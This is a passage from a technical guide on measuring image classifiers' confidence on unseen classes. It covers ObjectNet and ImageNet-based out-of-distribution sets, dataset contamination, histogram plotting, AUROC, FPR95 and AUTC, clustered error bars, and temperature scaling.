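| **Unseen classes** | Unseen classes photographed as in ImageNet, mean confidence $c$ | ObjectNet's unseen classes, mean confidence $d$ |

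No published study appears to have run this comparison on ObjectNet, so what follows is reasoning about the design, with invented numbers.

The simplest test compares only $a$ and $d$. Adding the known classes from ObjectNet splits that gap into two parts:

$$a - d = (a - b) + (b - d)$$

The term $a - b$ is the drop from changing the look of the photographs while keeping the classes fixed, and $b - d$ is the drop from changing the classes while keeping the look fixed. With the ImageNet-like images of unseen classes, we can also split the total drop as $a - d = (a - c) + (c - d)$, where the classes change first and then the look.

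Suppose the means are $a = 0.80$, $b = 0.45$, $c = 0.60$ and $d = 0.40$. Confidence drops by 0.40 overall. New classes account for only 0.05 of that drop in the ObjectNet photographs, but 0.20 in the ImageNet-like ones. Their effect therefore depends on the kind of photograph. The classifier hardly responds to unfamiliar objects in odd photographs, perhaps because the oddness has already removed most of its confidence. A researcher who ran only the ObjectNet comparison would underestimate how well the classifier responds to unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

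The five classifiers below have the same mean on ObjectNet's unseen classes, so that number could not tell them apart:

| $a$: ImageNet, known | $b$: ObjectNet, known | $c$: ImageNet-like, unseen | $d$: ObjectNet, unseen | What the pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Confidence responds to the look of the photograph and ignores new classes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Confidence responds to new classes and ignores the look |
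| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Confidence responds to both, and the effects add up |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Confidence responds to new classes only in ordinary-looking photographs |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Confidence is low on everything |

People usually interpret a low histogram as showing that confidence is low because the objects are outside the classifier's list of classes. That interpretation is clearly right only for the classifier in the second row. The classifier in the first row would label a fork in an ordinary photograph as a spatula with its usual confidence.

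Each pair of sets should differ as little as possible apart from the difference being tested. The ImageNet validation images should come only from the classes that match ObjectNet's 113, because otherwise $a - b$ would also reflect differences between classes, such as dogs and kitchenware. Barbu and colleagues restricted ImageNet in this way when measuring accuracy, and found the matching classes slightly harder than average. The two unseen sets should also contain the same objects where possible, such as forks. The mix of classes can matter a great deal. ResNet-152 correctly classified 60–80% of ObjectNet's plungers and drills but fewer than 5% of its plates, and confidence may vary in a similar way.

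Even with matched classes, $b - d$ reflects both the unfamiliarity of the new classes and the classifier's mistakes. The classifier gets every unseen-class image wrong but some known-class images right, and correct predictions usually have higher confidence. To separate the two effects, the researcher can split ObjectNet's known-class images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. If forks receive about the same confidence as misclassified teapots, confidence reflects the chance of an error but not whether the object's class was known. That may be enough for a user who only wants to discard wrong labels, but it wouldn't support a claim that the classifier recognises unfamiliar objects.

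### Pictures that contain a known class

So far, "unseen" has rested on the label attached to each picture, but a picture can contain things its label doesn't mention. *In or Out?* reports a manual audit of sets that researchers commonly use as OOD images for ImageNet. The auditors looked at 400 random images from each set and left unclear cases out of the count. A selection of the results:

| OOD set | Content | Share showing an ImageNet-1K object |
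|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy part | Classes from the larger ImageNet collection | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | Classes from the larger ImageNet collection | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Classes from the larger ImageNet collection | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants | 2.5% |

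The graded benchmark in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* came out at 38.2%.

Some of this contamination is categorical, where a whole class in the OOD set matches an ImageNet class. For instance, Places has the class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The rest is incidental, as when a picture of a table knife also shows a plate, or an image of a "striped" texture shows a zebra.

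Contamination usually makes the histogram look worse. If a share $p$ of the images contain known objects, the mean confidence over the whole set is

$$m_{\text{observed}} = (1 - p)\,m_{\text{clean}} + p\,m_{\text{contaminated}}$$

Suppose 30% of the images are mislabelled, and a classifier's mean confidence is 0.40 on the clean images and 0.80 on the mislabelled ones. The observed mean is then 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. Removing the mislabelled images would lower it by nearly a quarter, to 0.40.

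Stray objects raise some classifiers' mean confidence more than others'. A better classifier might recognise more of these objects and have a mean confidence of 0.9 on them, while a weaker one has 0.5. If both have a clean mean of 0.40, their observed means are 0.55 and 0.43, and the weaker classifier looks more cautious because it recognised fewer of the objects. *In or Out?* shows real cases of this. In one, a vision transformer, a newer type of network, correctly identified oranges behind a flying fox (a kind of bat) with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as an error. A ResNet-50 called the same picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success.

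Removing contaminated images can change the results considerably. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, cleaning Species reduced the false positive rate by 25.6% for softmax confidence and by 33.2% for a rival detector based on the network's internal features. For one strong detector, over 85% of the supposed false positives on Species contained ImageNet objects. Earlier comparisons should also be read with care, because their images may have been contaminated too. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* found that confidence on Places overlapped with confidence on ImageNet. If it used the usual selection from Places, part of the overlap may come from hay and seashores that the classifier recognised correctly.

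The audit did not cover ObjectNet, but there is reason to expect contamination there. ObjectNet's checkers verified that each picture showed the intended object, but they did not check whether it also showed objects from ImageNet classes. The pictures come from kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and washrooms, and ImageNet has classes for refrigerators, bath towels, shower curtains and dining tables.

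Near-synonyms are another risk. ObjectNet has separate classes for "pillow" and "throw pillow", while ImageNet has only "pillow". If the list of overlapping classes links only ObjectNet's "pillow" to ImageNet, every throw pillow will count as unseen. The same could happen with ObjectNet's "handbag" and ImageNet's "purse", or with ObjectNet's "spoon" and ImageNet's "wooden spoon". Because only some spoons are wooden, dropping the "spoon" class would lose valid out-of-distribution images, but keeping it would let in wooden spoons, which ImageNet covers. Checking individual images solves the problem but takes more work.

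A single researcher could carry out an audit like the published one. If the true contamination rate is 30%, an estimate from 400 random images would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 400}$, or about 2.3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to decide whether the whole set needs cleaning. Inspecting only the images with high confidence would remove the stray objects that the classifier recognised and leave in those it missed, which could push the mean confidence below its value on a clean set. Ideally, whoever checks the images should not know the classifier's confidence on them.

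*In or Out?* introduces a cleaner set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five guesses displayed beside it because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind. They removed any image that was ambiguous or showed even part of an ImageNet object. But 35 of the 64 classes come from Species, so NINCO has far more photographs of nature than of household objects, which makes it a poor match for ObjectNet's images of things like forks.

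### Pictures chosen to fool a classifier

The four-set comparison still lacks $c$, the confidence on unseen classes in photographs that look like ImageNet's. ImageNet-1K is part of a larger collection, usually called ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, whose makers gathered all its images in the same way. Unseen classes taken from this collection should therefore look roughly like ImageNet-1K's photographs.

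Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this for ImageNet-O, but also filtered the images with a classifier. They deleted the ImageNet-1K classes from the larger collection, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, and kept those it classified with high confidence. From these, they selected 2,000 clear images by hand. One example is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops.

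The filter makes ImageNet-O unsuitable for estimating a typical level of confidence. If a classifier's confidence on unseen classes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its mean is 0.5. Keeping only the images above 0.8 raises the mean to 0.9, although the classifier hasn't changed. Another classifier will not be this confident on every one of these images, but it will share some of the first one's mistakes.

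Hendrycks and colleagues found that the images were also hard for other networks to detect as OOD. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, whose chance level equals the share of OOD images in the test. With 2,000 OOD images and about 10,000 ID images, chance is 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and the best vision transformer they describe scored 24.8%.

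*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* compared average confidence directly. The ResNets, and ensembles of up to 30 of them, had higher confidence on ImageNet-O than on ordinary ImageNet images. The epinets did slightly better but still hardly distinguished the two sets of images. Rescaling the logits with temperatures tuned on ImageNet improved detection by less than 2%.

The ensemble result seems to conflict with the experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, in which averaging several networks lowered confidence on unfamiliar letters. The choice of images probably explains much of the difference. Averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree. Every member of these ensembles was a ResNet-50, the architecture used to select ImageNet-O, so the members would tend to be wrong about these images in similar ways. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional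 Shifts* takes the larger ResNets' lower confidence on ImageNet-O as a sign of better generalisation, but their confidence could also be lower partly because they are less like the network used to choose the images.

ImageNet-O also comes with a list of 200 ImageNet classes, and evaluators discard the other 800 logits before applying the softmax. Suppose the top class is one of the 200 and has a probability of 0.3 over all 1,000 classes. If the 200 classes have a total probability of 0.5, the top class's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Confidences from this protocol are therefore not comparable with those computed over all 1,000 classes, even for the same classifier and images.

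ImageNet-O is still useful as a stress test. High confidence on its images shows that a classifier can be confidently wrong about unseen classes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on forks.

### Unseen classes that look like ImageNet

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a set closer to what the four-set comparison needs. It contains 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes, and they did not choose the images for being hard. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and they used the tree to remove doubtful classes. They excluded each ImageNet-1K class along with everything above and below it, so that "frozen dessert" could not bring in pictures of ice cream. They also dropped all living things because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent. For example, WordNet does not place cattle under "herbivore".

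A classifier may also learn something other than its official labels. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may learn to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would be an unusual example of a known class. Yang and colleagues therefore broadened each ImageNet class as far up the WordNet tree as they could without merging it with another, and excluded everything in the broadened classes. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, because some classes are distinct in WordNet but not in photographs. For example, almost every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class.

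ImageNet-OOD has two limits as a source for $c$. The broadening step probably removes some of the closest relatives of known classes, so confidence on the remaining images may be lower than it would be on objects as similar as forks and spatulas. The final check for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person looked at every retained image, so some incidental contamination is likely. A researcher studying household objects would do best to take the relevant classes from ImageNet-OOD, add classes such as forks from ImageNet-21K where they exist, and check those pictures individually.

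Yang and colleagues used their set, ImageNet-OOD, to compare the effects of the two shifts. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They divided each set into 100 groups by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet image in the features of a separate network, then measured how well scores from a ResNet-50 classifier separated each group from ImageNet. At similar distances, recent OOD detectors reacted more strongly to renditions of known classes than to new classes. In one example, zooming an ostrich picture left the predicted label unchanged but moved the picture sharply towards the OOD end of two detectors' rankings.

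This result makes it plausible that confidence responds only to the look of a photograph, as in the first row of the table of patterns. It is weaker evidence about the confidence histogram, because Yang and colleagues found that the newer detectors were more prone to the problem than plain softmax confidence. They also found that the newer detectors were barely better than softmax confidence at detecting the new classes across 13 network architectures. The size of the effect may also differ, because ImageNet-R's drawings are a different kind of change from ObjectNet's angles and backgrounds.

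UIMNET, a test-bed for uncertainty estimates, splits ImageNet itself. It uses some classes for training and holds out others as unseen classes for testing, much as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did in their experiment with dogs. Both groups come from one collection, so any difference in look should come mostly from the objects themselves. But the researcher must train a new classifier on the reduced list of classes. The split cannot test an existing 1,000-class classifier, which already has labels for the held-out classes, and a classifier with fewer classes may have a different general level of confidence. UIMNET is therefore better for comparing training methods than for checking a finished ImageNet classifier.

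### Objects the classifier met in pretraining

Many current classifiers are first trained on a large collection of web images, then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The web collection almost certainly includes forks, and possibly captions that call them forks. A fork still counts as an unseen class, but low confidence on forks would show only that the classifier handles objects outside the 1,000 classes well, not how it behaves on an object that was absent from all of its training.

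Hendrycks and colleagues advise training only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes before testing on ImageNet-O, because they say the test becomes trivial for models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. In their own experiment, however, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K before training it on ImageNet-1K raised its ImageNet-O score only from 16.2% to 21.9%. They consider even this gain less meaningful than it looks, because the pretraining data overlapped with the test images. Prior exposure evidently helps but isn't enough to solve the test, at least when the final training no longer includes the extra classes.

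*In or Out?* likewise found that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps detection, particularly for methods that use a network's internal features, and that the type of pretraining makes a large difference. Part of that benefit may come from pretraining images that include the test objects, and part from better features in general. A researcher could estimate the combined effect on forks by comparing two classifiers with the same architecture and the same 1,000 labels, one trained on ImageNet alone and the other pretrained on web data. Isolating the effect of having forks in the pretraining data would take another pretraining run with the forks removed, which few researchers could afford.

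A classifier may also have been trained on the test photographs themselves. ObjectNet's images have been online for years, and a web-scale training set could include some of them. The red border makes copies easier to find if nobody cropped it off and the training data are open to inspection. If the data are not open, a researcher can only state what is known about them and describe forks as outside the label list, without calling them new to the classifier.

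## Computing, plotting and summarising the two distributions

The measurement requires running each image set through the classifier once. For example, the in-distribution (ID) set could be ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set could be the roughly 32,000 ObjectNet images of unseen classes.

1. Crop the red border from the ObjectNet images. Then apply the same resizing, cropping and colour normalisation to both sets, with the settings used in training.
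2. Run the classifier and save all $K$ logits for every image in both sets.
3. Compute the softmax over all $K$ classes. Record the largest probability, the predicted label and the image's true class.
4. Choose one set of bin edges and count the images of each set in each bin.
5. Divide each count by the size of its own set, and draw both histograms on the same axes.
6. State the number of images and classes in each set.

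Both sets of images need the same preprocessing. If a script resizes ObjectNet's images differently, any effect of the resizing on confidence will look like a response to new objects. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers, CIFAR-100 images and random noise, and normalises all of them with the colour statistics of CIFAR-10's training images.

Saving every logit for these 82,000 images takes only about 330 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the researcher can then compute entropy or try a shorter list of classes without running the classifier again.

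Dividing each count by the size of its set prevents the larger set from looking more prominent. With raw counts, ImageNet's bars would be about 1.5 times as tall as ObjectNet's even if the two distributions were identical. The stated sample size should be the number of images plotted. Ray, for example, used 5,000 of the 26,032 house-number images to train part of a new detector and tested on the other 21,032.

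The ID histogram should include the images the classifier gets wrong. Mistakes tend to have lower confidence, so leaving them out would make the classifier look better at separating ID from OOD images than it is in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel used every test image in their image experiments.

### Why the OOD histogram needs a partner

Take a classifier whose confidences on unseen classes fall into five bins of width 0.2, from lowest to highest, as 25%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 15%. Half of the images have a confidence below 0.4, which many people would call low. That histogram is compatible with very different degrees of separation:

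| ID images in each bin, lowest to highest | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 20, 15, 15% | 0.50 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 50% | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100% | 0.93 |

In the first row, confidence carries no information about whether an object's class is known. In the last row, it is a good detector.

Comparisons between training methods are especially prone to this problem. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) plots the confidences of several CIFAR-100 classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and on random noise. The paper reports that its own method and mixup, which trains on blends of images, were best at avoiding high confidence on Tiny-ImageNet. Label smoothing trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, so it could easily lower confidence on CIFAR-100's own images too, and plots of OOD confidence can't show whether it did.

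### Bins, and the two ends of the scale

Wide bins can exaggerate small differences or hide large ones. If one classifier gives every fork a confidence of 0.19 and another gives every fork 0.21, bins of width 0.2 put these nearly equal values in different bars. The same bins put confidences of 0.81 and 0.999 in one bar, although the second indicates far less uncertainty.

Narrower bins are noisier. With 50 bins, the ObjectNet set would average 640 images per bin, and the height of a typical bar would vary randomly by about 4%. NINCO, the hand-checked set of 5,879 images, would average about 118 per bin, with variation of about 9%. These figures assume that the images are independent, so the real variation is larger. Drawing the plot at two or three bin widths shows whether its main features depend on the bin width.

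Confidence cannot fall below $1/K$ with $K$ classes, so Hein and colleagues start their histograms at 0.1 for ten-class classifiers and at 0.01 for CIFAR-100. With ten classes, values can fall only in the upper half of a bin from 0 to 0.2, and with three classes that bin is always empty. A vertical line at $1/K$ shows how close the confidences are to that of a uniform output.

Modern classifiers often give most ID images a confidence near 1, so the histogram has one tall bar that makes the others hard to see. A logarithmic scale for the bar heights makes the small bars visible, but it also makes a few stray images look more important than they are, and it doesn't spread out the confidences inside the tall bar. Plotting $\log_{10}(1-c)$ on the horizontal axis spreads them out, because confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become −1, −2 and −3.

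That plot needs some numerical care, because a computer may round a high confidence to exactly 1, and $\log 0$ is undefined. In 16-bit numbers, anything above about 0.9998 becomes 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured how much this rounding damages the ordering of images. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of the test images even in 32-bit, the usual precision. The AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 0.86 in 32-bit and 0.95 in 64-bit. On BREEDS, a task built from ImageNet, it was 0.89 in 32-bit and 0.94 in 64-bit. The classifier was the same at both precisions, so a comparison in 32-bit would have underrated how well its confidence detects wrong predictions.

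The paper recommends converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax. One can also compute the logarithm directly from the logits, without first forming a number close to 1. If $\hat{k}$ is the predicted class,

$$\log(1-c) = \log\sum_{k \neq \hat{k}} e^{z_k} - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

A cumulative curve avoids bins altogether. For each confidence $t$, it shows the share of images with confidence at or below $t$. In the five-bin example, with the ID histogram from the middle row of the table, the curves pass through these points:

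| Confidence $t$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID images at or below $t$ | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| OOD images at or below $t$ | 25% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

A user who plans to act only on labels with confidence above 0.8 can see that this threshold accepts 50% of ID images and 15% of OOD images.

*SELFOOD* (2023) uses a similar plot for text classifiers, with the maximum softmax probability against the percentile of the data. It sets the threshold at the lowest confidence of any ID text. With ordinary training, over half of the OOD texts passed that threshold. A single unusual ID example can lower the threshold substantially, so allowing a small share of ID examples to fall below it makes it more stable.

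### Fewer classes and several networks

Evaluators who use ImageNet-O keep only 200 of the 1,000 logits, and with ObjectNet it would be similarly tempting to keep only the 113 classes that it shares with ImageNet. If $A$ is the set of classes kept, the new confidence is

$$c_A = \frac{\max_{k \in A} p_k}{\sum_{k \in A} p_k}$$

Shortening the list of classes raises confidence if the predicted class stays on the list, but can lower it otherwise. For example, a picture of a fork might get 0.90 for a class outside $A$, 0.05 for each of two classes in $A$, and 0 for the rest. Restricting the list to $A$ lowers its confidence from 0.90 to 0.50, so the plot no longer shows a confident mistake. The lowest possible confidence also rises, from 1/1,000 to 1/113.

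If there is a good reason to shorten the list of classes, the shorter list should be used for both sets, and the ID images should come only from the classes kept. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* restricts its ImageNet images in this way when it compares them with ImageNet-O. The result applies to a classifier with the shorter list, which may not be the classifier anybody plans to use.

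An ensemble raises a similar question about what counts as its confidence. One option is to average the members' probabilities and then take the largest. Another is to take each member's largest probability and average those. The first can never exceed the second:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p_k^{(m)}$ is member $m$'s probability for class $k$. The two sides are equal only when the members share a top class. Members also disagree on difficult ID images, so if the histogram for forks shifts left, the one for teapots may too.

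Averaging logits gives yet another answer. If two members of a two-class ensemble give the same class 0.99 and 0.60, the average probability is about 0.80, but averaging their logits first gives 0.92. A caption that uses the term "ensemble confidence" should therefore include the calculation. Some ensemble scores measure variation between members rather than confidence. Ray averages the softmax outputs of five networks to make predictions, but measures the ensemble's uncertainty by how much the members' probabilities vary. Ray's average AUROC of 0.88 for ensembles is based on that variation, so it can't be compared directly with a confidence histogram.

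### Four numbers from one example

The most common summaries are mean confidence, the share of images above a threshold, AUROC and FPR95. Mean confidence is the ordinary average of $c(x)$ over a set. From bins, we can approximate it with the midpoints:

$$\bar{c}_{\text{ID}} \approx 0.05(0.1) + 0.10(0.3) + 0.15(0.5) + 0.20(0.7) + 0.50(0.9) = 0.70$$

$$\bar{c}_{\text{OOD}} \approx 0.25(0.1) + 0.25(0.3) + 0.20(0.5) + 0.15(0.7) + 0.15(0.9) = 0.44$$

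The mean doesn't show how widely confidence varies between images. An OOD mean of 0.44 could come from a classifier that gives every fork a confidence of 0.44, or from one that gives 44% of forks a confidence of 1 and the rest almost 0. Someone who acts only when confidence is above 0.8 would act on 44% of the forks with the second classifier and on none with the first.

The share above a threshold $t$ is the number of images with $c(x) > t$, divided by the size of the set. In the example, 70% of ID images and 30% of OOD images have confidence above 0.6. This is the most practical of the four numbers when someone will use that threshold, but it describes only that threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the OOD share but also rejects two-sevenths of the ID images accepted at 0.6.

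To estimate AUROC from $n$ ID images and $m$ OOD images, we compare every possible pair:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the confidences on ID image $i$ and OOD image $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the binned example, two images in the same bin count as a tie:

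| Bin | ID share | OOD share | OOD in lower bins, plus half of this bin | ID share × previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.038 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 15% | 20% | 60.0% | 0.090 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20% | 15% | 77.5% | 0.155 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50% | 15% | 92.5% | 0.463 |

The last column adds up to about 0.75, which is "fair" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer but call debatable. About 17% of the pairs share a bin, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.665, if the classifier is more confident on the OOD image in every such pair, to 0.838, if it is always more confident on the ID image. A researcher should therefore compute AUROC from the individual confidences and never from the bars.

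Squaring every confidence in the example would lower the means to about 0.55 and 0.27 but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Hein and colleagues note that an AUROC below 0.5 means OOD images tend to get higher confidence than in-distribution images.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common unseen objects are. If a user accepts labels with confidence above 0.6 and 10% of incoming images show unseen classes, about 4.5% of the accepted images will show them. If half of the incoming images show unseen classes, that share rises to 30%. Hendrycks and Gimpel give very unequal group sizes as a reason to report the area under the precision–recall curve too. That measure depends on the mix of images in the test, so it describes real use only if the mix is realistic.

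*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the probability that an OOD image is accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. In the example, 95% of ID images and 75% of OOD images score above 0.2, so FPR95 is 75%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't much better. In *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data*, a ResNet-50's softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82 and an average FPR95 of 67% over four OOD sets. FPR95 ranged from 55% on iNaturalist to 74% on Places.

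Readers can't tell from FPR95 alone where the threshold lies. In one example from *In or Out?*, both classifiers had a confidence threshold of 0.38. Few users would act on a label at that confidence, so FPR95 may count many OOD images as failures that would do no harm in practice. FPR95 also depends heavily on the least confident ID images. If the lowest bin held 6% of ID images instead of 5%, and images were spread evenly within each bin, the threshold would drop to 0.167 and FPR95 would rise to 79%.

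Two tests can have almost the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of classrooms and got an AUROC of 0.872 and an FPR95 of 67%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier trained to give low confidence on noise and tested on images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.874 but the FPR95 was 41%. They printed histograms beside these figures because AUROC and FPR95 show only how well the confidence values of in-distribution and OOD images are ordered. A histogram also shows how high the confidence values are and whether a small group of OOD images has confidence near 1.

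### Does the threshold have room for error?

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the standard measures for ignoring how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. They simulated nine detectors in three sets, with equal AUROC within each set. Two of the detectors order the images perfectly, so both have an AUROC of 1. One has a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores, so many thresholds would work, while the other has almost no gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors.

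They also found that papers define FPR95 differently. Some treat ID images as the positive class, as here. Others treat OOD images as positive, so that FPR95 is the share of *ID* images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the five-bin example, if images are spread evenly within the top bin, a threshold of about 0.93 would catch 95% of OOD images and reject 83% of ID images. The same two histograms can therefore have an FPR95 of 75% or 83%, depending on which class a paper treats as positive.

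To measure the gap, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). Their score runs from 0 for familiar images to 1 for unfamiliar ones, and we can use $1 - c$ as this score. At each threshold, they compute the share of ID images wrongly rejected and the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. Plotting each share against the threshold gives two curves, and the AUTC is the average of the areas under them. A perfect detector with the widest possible gap gets 0, and a random one gets 0.5.

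The measure turns out to be simpler than it looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the area under the first curve equals the mean score of the ID images, and the area under the second equals 1 minus the mean score of the OOD images. So with $1 - c$ as the score,

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{c}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{c}_{\text{OOD}})}{2}$$

In the example, AUTC is (1 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.37. AUTC therefore contains the same information as the difference between the mean confidences, and reporting the two means is clearer.

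Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC, a weakness it shares with means. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that AUTC rewards extreme scores even when calibrated ones would be more useful. AUTC and AUROC disagree in their comparison of two detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN adjusts the softmax and slightly perturbs each image, while SNGP is designed to respond to distance from the training data. With a small version of ImageNet as the out-of-distribution set, ODIN had the better AUROC (0.991 to 0.974) because it ordered the images more accurately, but SNGP had the better AUTC (0.26 to 0.34, where lower is better) because its scores for the two groups were further apart.

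Their argument about thresholds is more persuasive. Papers often set a threshold separately for each OOD set, but a deployed classifier needs one threshold for whatever arrives. For ODIN on house numbers, three ways of setting it gave these results:

| Threshold chosen so that | ID images rejected | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| both error rates are equal on the house numbers themselves | 18.5% | 18.5% |
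| 95% of ID images pass | 5.0% | 50.9% |
| both error rates are equal on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% |

Setting the threshold on the house numbers isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing it from ID images or from an OOD set not used in the final test, and keeping it fixed for every test set. In the fork example, a researcher could set it on half of ImageNet's validation images and apply it unchanged to the other half and to ObjectNet.

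### Error bars when images share a class

The usual formula for the standard error of the mean confidence assumes independent images, so it can overstate precision when many images show similar objects. With 32,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 / √32,000, or about 0.0014. But forks share a shape, so a classifier that mistakes one fork for a spatula will probably do the same with many others. Adding a hundred more forks would also reveal little about the classifier's confidence on ladles.

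*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may be about the same passage. It recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity within a group. If confidences within a class are no more alike than confidences across classes, the clustered error equals the ordinary one. If all images in a class have the same confidence, each class counts as a single observation.

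For classes of equal size $g$, a standard approximation multiplies the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1 + (g-1)\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the confidences of two images from the same class. ObjectNet has about 160 images in each of 200 unseen classes. A correlation of just 0.1 gives a factor of √16.9, or about 4.1, and a standard error of about 0.006. The 32,000 images then give the same precision as roughly 1,900 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would give the same precision as 200, and the standard error would be 0.018.

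AUROC and FPR95 have no such simple formula, but resampling works for all four summaries:

1. Draw 200 classes at random from the 200 unseen classes, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of each class drawn, and take them twice if the class was drawn twice.
3. Draw a new sample of ID images, and recompute every summary, including the threshold for FPR95.
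4. Repeat 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to group data should depend on how the data were sampled, because correlation alone could justify many different groupings. On that view, the ID classes don't need resampling, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the classifier's complete list and not a sample of it. The researcher can resample images within each class instead. The unseen classes stand for a much wider range of household objects, so they need resampling for any claim about unseen objects in general, but not for a claim about ObjectNet's 200 classes alone.

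The 200 classes are not a random sample of the objects a user might meet, though even class-level error bars treat them as one. *In or Out?* says of its own 64 classes that nobody can sample at random from the concepts that might occur at test time. The error bars show how much the result depends on which classes of this kind the collection contains, but not how much it would change with a different kind of object, such as farm machinery instead of kitchen utensils.

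ObjectNet's images may also resemble one another because the same worker took several in the same kitchen. If the files identify the workers, resampling by worker would show whether this matters.

To compare two classifiers, the researcher should use the same resampled classes and images for both and record the difference between their results for each resample. Classes that are hard for one classifier are often hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out in the difference. Two classifiers may therefore differ reliably even when their error bars overlap widely.

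## Separating low confidence from miscalibration

Suppose one ImageNet classifier has a mean confidence of 0.96 on forks and another has a mean of 0.13, and resampling shows that the difference is reliable. This doesn't show that the second classifier is better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong. The two could be the same network with one constant set differently after training, and they could agree on the label for every picture.

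That constant is the temperature $T$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary softmax has $T = 1$. Dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest, so temperature never changes the predicted label or the accuracy. To see what it does to confidence, let $\hat{k}$ be the predicted class and $d_k = z_{\hat{k}} - z_k$ the gap between the top logit and logit $k$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{z_{\hat{k}}/T}$ gives

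$$c_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \hat{k}} e^{-d_k/T}}$$

The gaps are never negative, so every term in the sum grows or stays the same as $T$ rises, and confidence falls. Confidence approaches $1/K$ at very high temperatures. At very low temperatures it approaches 1, unless two logits tie for the top. The mean over a set of forks moves smoothly between the same limits, so a researcher could choose almost any mean confidence from 0.001 to 1 in advance and find a temperature that produces it.

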